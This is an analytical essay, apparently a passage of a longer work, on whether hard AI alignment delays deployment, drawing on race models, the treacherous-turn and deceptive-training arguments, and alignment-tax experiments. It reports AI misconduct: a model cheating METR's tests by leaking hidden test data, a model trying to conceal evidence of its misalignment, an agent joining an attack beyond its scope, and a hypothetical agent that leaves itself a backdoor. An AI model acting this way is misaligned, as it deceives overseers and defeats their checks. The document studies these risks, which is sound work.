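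*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

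A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

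s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A large μ raises it, because differences in ability then decide the race and cutting corners gains little. For example, if μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take less care over safety. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best team and the second-best matters. The leader sets its safety level at that gap divided by e, which is just low enough to make the runner-up give up. The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas when μ is 2.

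| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, though knowing all capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own when μ and e are both low. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. The effect of information depends on how the race works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they discover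 they are close. In their model, public information is less dangerous than private information, except where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

Armstrong and colleagues' model holds the difficulty of alignment fixed, but a small change lets it vary. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one, so that a higher k means a larger alignment tax. The formula for uninformed teams becomes s = μ/(ken). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, raising k from 1 to 2 halves the safety that teams choose, from 0.4 to 0.2, and raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%, but it doesn't delay the AI's arrival.

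The model shows no delay because its set-up doesn't let any team wait. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which isn't true for some faults. An accounting agent that invents fewer receipts is easier to sell, so the alignment tax on that work is negative. If safety added to a team's score, every team would choose as much safety as possible, and competition would speed up alignment work. The race to the bottom therefore applies mainly to faults that buyers can't see or that harm somebody else.

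### Races in which a player can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the players more choice. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows by chance from round to round, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

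In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and the leader deploys the weaker version. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, so greater danger causes delay. When e is 0.6, the leader still deploys the weaker version even at the highest risk the example allows. These are the safest outcomes possible in the model, and real states might fail to coordinate on them.

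The example also illustrates what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. If research lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, two states that were holding back may both deploy it, which raises the overall chance of disaster. If alignment were harder and the risk stayed at 21%, the states would deploy later and disaster would be less likely. Once the states are deploying the powerful version at every stage, further safety research reduces the overall chance of disaster, because it no longer leads them to deploy something riskier.

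A state that is behind may gamble on early deployment if enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of working, because it expects to lose otherwise. The same state would act more carefully if it caught up, since it could then get equal performance at less risk. A state that is very far behind has too little chance of winning to take the gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. This supports the prediction about states that are behind, but the participants risked far less than a company or a government would.

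### Two ways in which alignment can be harder

In the models so far, "harder alignment" could mean either that an unaligned system is more dangerous or that safety takes longer to achieve. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) separates the two and finds they have opposite effects.

In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but they still rise if both firms advance together.

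The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means letting capability rise only as fast as safety does. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. A more dangerous technology therefore makes delay more likely, even without a government or treaty. Slower progress on safety favours racing, because firms that pace must then give up more growth.

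In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster, λ, is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. If both firms' profits would grow at a yearly rate a when they race, pacing is better for both only when

λ > (1 − g)a.

In an invented example, a is 10%, λ is 6%, and general AI is five years away at full speed. If safety research moves at half of full speed, g is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 5%. Both firms then do better by pacing, and general AI takes ten years, provided that neither firm can gain by breaking away alone. If alignment is twice as hard, g falls to 0.25 and the right-hand side rises to 7.5%. Both firms then prefer to race, and general AI arrives in five years, with about a one-in-four chance of disaster before then.

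In this model, harder alignment has brought general AI forward by five years. While the firms are pacing, deployment waits for alignment, as the strong version of the claim says, and a somewhat harder problem means a somewhat longer wait. Past a certain level of difficulty, waiting is no longer worth the lost profits and the delay disappears. The intrinsic difficulty of alignment, meaning how much work it takes, corresponds more closely to a low g than to a high λ, which counts against the claim here. In practice, a harder problem might well raise both the danger and the time needed, and the net effect would depend on which rose more.

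Secrecy also favours racing. The longer a firm can develop a model internally before its rival finds out, the larger the lead it can build before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that longer lags make pacing harder to sustain, so a long period of internal deployment would weaken whatever restraint the shared danger creates. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another. Firms that can respond need to see what their rivals are doing.

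### How much of the hurry comes from the externality

A lab that slows down reduces the risk to everyone but counts only the benefit to itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect in a model of three labs moving from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

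The gap of more than four years is how long misalignment would delay deployment if the labs acted together. Competition removes that delay. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until racing labs would choose that speed.

The externality alone explains little of the labs' hurry. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, by 0.083. If impatience and the externality were the only pressures, a lab would accept any extra month that lowered the hazard by at least about 0.0075. The rest of the hurry must come from competition for commercial leadership. In the model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because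 none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added, but real publication is slower and less complete.

Delay helps in this model mainly because safety researchers use the time to learn. If they learned nothing, and the danger came only from capable systems existing, moving slowly would just expose everyone to those systems for longer. A lab that thought alignment was hopeless would then have no safety reason to wait. Extreme difficulty would thus remove the delay that moderate difficulty would cause, as it does in the model by Fudenberg and Koh when firms stop pacing.

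Gan finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. The cautious lab's model would arrive much later, but customers could buy general AI from a rival.

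## Why a system could be useful without being controllable

In the tax example, the practice knew how often the agent got returns wrong. Real buyers mostly learn a system's error rate from experience, so a fault lowers what they will pay only if they see it. A misaligned system may fail in daily use, fail only in rare or new situations, or hide its failures, and only the first of these reliably reduces the developer's sales.

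### Failures that a buyer would and would not notice

House-cleaning robots are an example of the visible kind. Carlsmith expects that if they prove hard to make safe, companies will struggle to make money from them, so few dangerous robots will reach people's homes. He also expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps too safe, since less perfect cars could have replaced human drivers earlier. In both cases the fault delays the product, as the claim about hard alignment predicts.

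Boeing's 737 MAX had a fault that appeared only in rare situations. Its flight-control software could push the nose down if a sensor gave a false reading. Airlines had ordered thousands of the planes before two of them crashed. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders, but Boeing bore these costs only after the aircraft was in service.

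AI agents can also fail in situations that most customers never create. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. A company that uses such a model for ordinary office work might never see this behaviour.

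Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong on one job in 100,000 (the figures are invented). A firm that gives it 50 jobs a week would see such a failure about once every 38 years, so it has little reason to pay less for the agent. If 10,000 firms used the agent in the same way, there would be about 260 such failures a year. Großmann makes the general point that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures at scale.

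Suppose a coding agent writes good software for a bank but leaves itself a way to get back in after the bank removes its access. The bank tests whether the software works, and it does, so the failure stays hidden. The agent is useful enough that the bank would pay full price for it, but the bank doesn't fully control it. Experiments in the next section test whether systems can have hidden failures like this without visible ones.

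### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument about hidden failures in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It can be put as follows.

1. An AI with goals that its developers would reject can usually achieve more of them once it is free than while it is under test.
2. If it is intelligent enough to work this out, it will behave well in tests.
3. Developers rely on tests to decide whether to release an AI.
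4. Therefore, developers may release an AI with hostile goals, which will act on them once people can no longer stop it.

Bostrom calls that last step the treacherous turn. He imagines a long period in which smarter systems really are safer, as with driverless cars that crash less often as they improve. People learn to trust more intelligent systems, and that trust becomes misplaced only when a system can plan around its overseers. Misalignment would cause no delay in this story, because each new system is more useful than the last and the good safety record encourages release.

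Tests can do little to detect a system that hides its goals. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is safe, a 5% chance that it is unsafe and will show it in tests, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe and will hide it. If the system passes every test, the chance that it is safe rises to 90/95, or about 94.7%, and more tests of the same kind can't raise it further.

The same calculation shows a problem with the argument. The 5% probability that a system hides its goals must be based on something other than the system's behaviour, and if good behaviour never counts against it, nobody can learn from experience that the figure is too high. The argument also assumes that the AI has goals that reach beyond its tests and becomes good at deception before anyone catches a clumsy attempt. Carlsmith expects simple systems to deceive in simple ways, much as children do, but he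 warns that people who can spot a child's lie may not spot one told by an adult much cleverer than they are.

Bostrom's treacherous turn can happen without earlier deception. In another of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy and pursues it by doing excellent work. The fault appears only later, when the AI becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing before then, because the AI had not been pretending.

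### Cotra's model that learns to please its trainers

Ajeya Cotra, an AI-risk researcher, described in 2022 how ordinary training might produce a deceptive system. She imagined a company that trains a model on many kinds of computer work and rewards it based on how people judge the results.

1. The company rewards work that looks good to its human graders.
2. The graders have biases and make mistakes, so the model sometimes scores higher by misleading them than by being honest.
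3. A capable model that understands its own training can often tell when this is the case.
4. Therefore, training favours a model that does whatever scores best, and such a model has a reason to take control of its scores if it ever can.

Until then, the model works hard and produces what people ask for, which makes it a good product. Graders can punish the lies they catch, but the model may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. Carlsmith gives the same warning.

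The most doubtful step in Cotra's argument is the one from rewarded behaviour to a general pursuit of reward. Training might instead give the model a collection of habits, including honesty, that work well enough on most tasks. Cotra also assumes that the company is in a hurry and takes only fairly basic precautions, so her conclusion is about what happens without a better method. Graders who make mistakes will also sometimes reward bad work, such as code that passes its tests but doesn't work as intended. Customers would notice some of that, so the process Cotra describes should produce visible failures as well as hidden ones, and the visible ones may delay the product.

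### Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment would.

1. The same general skills, such as forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, help in almost every field.
2. An AI that lacks these skills gets corrected by events, because its predictions and plans fail.
3. Events don't correct an AI in the same way for having goals that its developers didn't intend.
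4. Therefore, when an AI becomes able to work well far outside its training, its skills will carry over and its alignment probably won't.

*Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on Bostrom's idea, describes a toy model in which a narrow AI suddenly becomes general, breaking the assumptions that had kept it safe. People call this change the "sharp left turn". The treacherous turn comes later, when the AI becomes capable of taking over the world. In between, the AI would be general and probably very useful, but its developers would no longer have good grounds to trust it. The page also notes that general ability helps with many tasks, while having exactly the same goals as a human helps with relatively few.

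Like Salib, Soares compares AI development to human evolution, which produced brains that people have used to reach the Moon and invent contraception. The comparison is less convincing if developers watch what happens and intervene. As Carlsmith observes in a related discussion, people will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Customers' complaints about unwanted behavior also provide some of the correction that Soares says is missing. His argument therefore depends on how fast an AI moves into new fields. Its developer can find and fix a small failure in each field if the AI enters them one at a time, but may not have time if it enters them all within a month.

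### Systems that pass their tests

Carlsmith accepts much of the case for a delay. Developers may want profit, power, prestige or solutions to social problems, but a system has to be useful to provide any of these. A system is of little use if it can't understand what people want, follows instructions without common sense, doesn't check when it is unsure, or immediately tries to hack its own reward. He doesn't expect anyone to deploy an obviously useless system on purpose, and he expects even reckless developers to test extensively first.

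He therefore asks whether the standards that systems meet in testing are high enough to guarantee good behaviour on every later input. He is particularly concerned about whether a system will seek power in ways nobody intended. A system may deceive its testers, but he thinks testing can fall short even without deception, because the world may change quickly, the developer may not understand how the system works, and the system may gain knowledge and abilities after its release.

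More testing helps with some of this. If a failure occurs on one input in 100,000, a developer could run 300,000 tests and have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But this holds only if the tests resemble later use. A developer that never thought to give hundreds of agents an impossible task can't learn from its tests how they would behave. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. This is a worst-case result, so a developer may still be able to certify a system for a narrow job.

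Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much more intelligent than people. They keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. With the right rewards, the chimpanzees will design vaccines, cure cancer and devise military strategies. But they don't care about helping people, and would take power if it brought them more food and entertainment. Good results in testing also make a system harder to hold back.

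If a pandemic broke out, governments would be under strong pressure to ask the chimpanzees for a vaccine. Some people would also use them to win elections or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refused to use them would be at a losing disadvantage. As people found more uses for the chimpanzees, some chimpanzees would eventually get a chance to seize power. Carlsmith thinks the same could happen with AI, even if people knew or strongly suspected that a system would seek power in some realistic circumstances. Even if most developers were cautious, it could still happen if a few others thought the danger was small or the reward was worth it.

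The chimpanzees do excellent work by assumption, so the analogy can't show that useful but uncontrolled systems are easy to build. It shows only that people would want to use such systems if they had them. Carlsmith also points out that drug companies compete to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and legal liability keep standards up. For this comparison to support the claim that hard alignment causes delay, AI developers would have to be required, like drug companies, to prove that a product is safe before they sell it.

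### One date for a working system and another for an aligned one

In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky roughly estimates how much longer it would take to build an aligned system than an unaligned one. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of building an aligned system. He proposes that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

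If the careless project takes T years, the careful one takes at least

T + min(T/2, 2)

years. It takes at least four and a half years if the careless project takes three, and at least eight if the careless project takes six.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes mainly from other kinds of engineering. He says most of the cost of a rocket goes into preventing an explosion, and that NASA wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. He suggests that surgeons would work much faster if their patients were large plants and they were free to kill a tenth of them. A careful AI project might have to build a separate AI to inspect the first, and get human approval for every major action. Because nobody knows in advance which part will fail, the project would have to make every part stronger than necessary.

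These comparisons make some extra time plausible, but they don't measure it. The 50% figure is Yudkowsky's judgement, and he chose examples in which safety is known to be expensive. The careless project in his comparison builds a superintelligence with no regard for whether anyone could use it safely, whereas a company that wants customers has to do some alignment work before its first sale.

This suggests a model with two kinds of alignment work. Let R be the year in which a system first has the necessary abilities, v the years needed to remove the faults that buyers would notice, and h the further years needed to remove the rest. Then

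year of the first working product = R + v,

year of the first aligned system = R + v + h.

The table assumes that R is 2030, with invented values for v and h.

| | v | h | Working product | Aligned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of fault are easy to remove | 1 | 2 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Hidden and rare faults are hard to remove | 1 | 12 | 2031 | 2043 |
| Visible faults are hard to remove | 6 | 2 | 2036 | 2038 |

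The total difficulty of alignment doesn't determine the date of deployment. Alignment takes ten years longer to solve in the second row than in the first, but the product goes on sale in the same year. In the third row, alignment takes only five years longer than in the first, yet the product is delayed by five years. Carlsmith's central worry corresponds to the second row.

The strong version of the claim holds in the second row only if everyone able to sell the product in 2031 waits until 2043. Aschenbrenner expects boards and governments to insist on something like this. They would have to keep insisting for twelve years, while the product performed well in every demonstration.

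The model treats v and h as separate, but work on visible faults can affect the hidden ones. A method that gives the system the right goals may remove both kinds at once. But a developer that only penalises the lies it catches may get a product sooner and be left with faults that are harder to find. In the model, that would shrink v and increase h, so the first date would come sooner and the second might come later.

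### The user's task and everyone else's interests

Even completely solving alignment for the user may leave other people badly off. Großmann draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes several things an AI could be aligned with, from a person's instructions and intentions to interests and values. Customers pay mainly for alignment with instructions and intentions, which corresponds to Wentworth's task alignment. It is also easier to train for, because a developer can collect thousands of examples of a well-written contract but not of a just society.

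Großmann describes how cheap AI could harm public institutions while satisfying its users. People could always send an office hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings, but few did because it took too much time and money. If an AI can write them for almost nothing, the volume may overwhelm the office. Each user still gets the documents they asked for, so none has a reason to stop paying.

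Groups of agents may also be more useful to a business than single agents, but less ethical. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that Anthropic had trained to follow a written set of principles. Organisations of several agents achieved their business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions scored lower on ethical criteria. Großmann cautions that such studies don't establish that each agent was perfectly aligned on its own. Still, a buyer who looked only at business results would have chosen the less ethical option.

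Markets do reward some wider good conduct. A hospital would pay more for an agent that doesn't discriminate against patients, because patients can sue the hospital. But nobody has a comparable legal claim against the person who sends an office 500 applications.

Großmann argues that human values conflict, change over time and may change under the influence of AI, so an AI has no fixed target to match. If he is right, alignment with human values may never be finished. A strong claim that deployment has to wait for alignment would then imply that nobody will ever deploy general AI, which is hard to believe when companies already sell systems for narrower purposes. The claim is more plausible if alignment means only doing what developers and users intend.

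### Longer tasks

Defenders of the claim can answer that general AI will have to do much longer tasks than today's products, with less supervision, and that longer tasks expose more faults. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of serious misbehaviour that averages one incident per 1,000 hours of work. The chance of at least one incident in t hours is then

1 − e^(−t/1000).

This is about 0.1% for a one-hour job, 15% for a month's work (160 hours), and 86% for a year's work (2,000 hours). Buyers would hardly notice the fault in one-hour jobs, but they would see it in most year-long projects. Some faults may not appear at all in short jobs. For example, an hour's work can't show how an agent would treat a budget that has to last until December.

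This is a good reply for rare failures. Deployable general AI has to do most intellectual work, including long projects, so a fault that is rare today may become common before general AI goes on sale. In the two-date model, some of the work in h would move into v. A company could reduce the problem by dividing a year's project into months and checking each month's result, but it would have to pay for the checks.

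The reply is less convincing for hidden failures. An agent that misbehaves only when nobody will catch it gets more opportunities during a long, unsupervised project. It may reveal itself by making a mistake, or it may misbehave without being caught.

Carlsmith calls early, correctable misbehaviour a "warning shot" and thinks it should make people very worried. But he says it may not be enough, because people may recognise the problem without being able to solve it, and some developers may go ahead anyway. More capable systems may also produce fewer warnings, because they can better predict what people will catch. He compares this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, while the problem continued to grow. He accepts that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which would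 make warnings more effective.

### Trust inside the company

A second reply is that developers need to trust the models they use themselves. A developer that lets a model write its training code and manage its computers gives the model more power than most customers would. If the model has hidden goals, it could corrupt the next model or copy itself to computers outside the company. The developer would suffer much of this harm directly, so it has a stronger reason for caution than a firm whose mistakes mainly harm its clients.

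A developer can use a model it only partly trusts. For example, it can let the model write code while an employee approves each change, or have a second AI inspect the work. These precautions slow research down, but the developer can start using the model immediately.

In this case, the developer's suspicion delays internal deployment. A developer that strongly suspects hidden goals will check more and hand over control later, even if the model is aligned. Without that suspicion, it will hand over control early, even to a dangerous model. Hard alignment might therefore cause no delay inside the company, while alignment that is easy to achieve but hard to verify could cause a long one.

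## Experiments on alignment training, reliability and usefulness

The previous section used invented values for v, the years needed to remove the faults that buyers would notice, and h, the further years needed to remove the rest. Nobody has measured either for general AI, but experiments on existing models give some idea of the drawbacks of alignment training and the faults it leaves behind.

### A small aligned model and a large unaligned one

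OpenAI found that a little alignment training could make a model much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
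3. The first model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers adjusted the first model to score higher.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so the careful prompting that Wentworth recommended made up only part of the difference. On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should only use information from the text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time.

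The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, more alignment work was then more cost-effective than a larger model. GPT-3's misalignment made it less useful, as the claim about delay requires, but OpenAI could fix much of the problem cheaply and so had little reason to delay release.

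InstructGPT also showed an alignment tax, at first scoring lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the third step. Customers may not have noticed the remaining loss, because such tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of their requests. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A model can therefore score lower on tests while becoming more useful to its customers.

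The contractors could reward only what they saw, which was single answers rather than months of unsupervised work. InstructGPT also usually obeyed harmful requests. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Training a model to refuse such requests is a different task, and the customer making the request won't pay extra for it.

### The alignment tax in reasoning models

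Refusal training can reduce performance much more in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by giving an ordinary model extra training in reasoning. They trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, using one set with short, fixed reasoning before each refusal and another with long reasoning. They measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions got a harmful answer.

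| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals made it almost harmless but erased all its gains from reasoning training. Training it on refusals with long reasoning lowered accuracy by about 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

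The trade-off varied from model to model. With the long-reasoning examples, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on a difficult science test, while the share of its answers that were harmful fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the same test and became slightly more harmful.

The training was also crude. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and came after the reasoning training had finished, so the model could not practise both together. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the safety tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, whereas Huang and colleagues' model lost the most accuracy when trained on their shortest examples. The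 choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than length alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives an exact definition of this tax. If J₀ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J₁ its performance afterwards, the tax is

max(0, J₀ − J₁).

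The paper's proposed method tries to keep the tax at zero by choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for verifiable results. The paper's definition of the tax doesn't allow negative values, and it leaves out any gain in usefulness outside reasoning, where InstructGPT improved most.

Some evidence suggests that safety and reasoning don't have to conflict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared how well 32 models resisted attempts to make them misbehave. The three safest were all reasoning models. However, the models' developers may have put very different amounts of work into safety, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made those three safer.

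Dividing a loss of accuracy by the yearly rate of progress converts it into a delay. If developers gained a hypothetical 20 points a year on the tests that Huang and colleagues used, the 7-point loss would set them back about four months, and the 31-point loss from short refusals about a year and a half. But they would accept the delay only if something made them do the safety training. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a high alignment tax gives people a reason to use unaligned but more capable models, in which case the tax reduces safety and causes no delay.

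### What cheating did to a time horizon

Refusals are mostly meant to protect other people from the user, whereas reward hacking should concern the user, because the model's work looks finished when it isn't. In June 2026, one model did this often enough to spoil a measurement of its capabilities.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task would take a person. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing a job that would take a person two hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding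 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

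| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Horizon beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

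A model's measured success rate can depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the runs with cheating are left out (two successes in four), and 80% if cheating counts as success.

The usefulness lost to cheating depends on what the model could have done honestly. If it could have solved all six of those tasks, misalignment deprived its user of six finished jobs. If it could have solved none, the user lost only the time spent finding out that the tasks weren't done. The table doesn't show how many it could have solved, so the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure lost usefulness.

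METR's other evidence suggests that much of the gap did not reflect real ability. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. Transformer puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

Even so, the result supports the claim that misalignment makes a capable system harder to use. METR designed its tasks so that a program could grade them, but METR still had to look for cheating to tell how good the model was. A software company that accepts code because it passes tests would have the same problem. The problem would be smaller if the company had no hidden answers for the model to find, or if clearer instructions reduced the cheating, as METR thinks they can.

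METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A lower cheating rate would therefore not prove that the next model was better aligned, though it would make the model easier to sell. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

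### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

If reliability rose automatically with capability, misalignment and other faults would cause little delay, because developers would remove them simply by building better models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether reliability rises with capability, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model, working as an agent, attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It attempted each task five times under the same conditions, and again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

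One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always gets the same 80% of tax returns right and the other 20% wrong, while a second has an 80% chance of getting each return right. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. An accountant could learn which returns not to give the first agent, whereas the second could fail on any return.

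Over the 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the research tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Benchek and colleagues found the same weakness in accounting, where models got hardly any task right on all eight attempts.

Other kinds of reliability improved. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of how likely they were to have succeeded, although on the research tasks they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

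Many models still did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, though the newest models had generally made modest progress. This measure is the closest to Wentworth's bottleneck, because an agent that succeeds with one wording and fails with another evidently has the ability but doesn't always apply it.

These results make it plausible that hard alignment would delay AI that works unattended. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They say coding assistants were widely adopted, despite being far from perfectly reliable, because people reviewed their output.

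It is unclear how much of this delay would come from misalignment. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded value alignment, and they acknowledge that an agent could score perfectly on every measure and still pursue the wrong goal. An agent may also be inconsistent because it lacks skill. The experiments used only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each.

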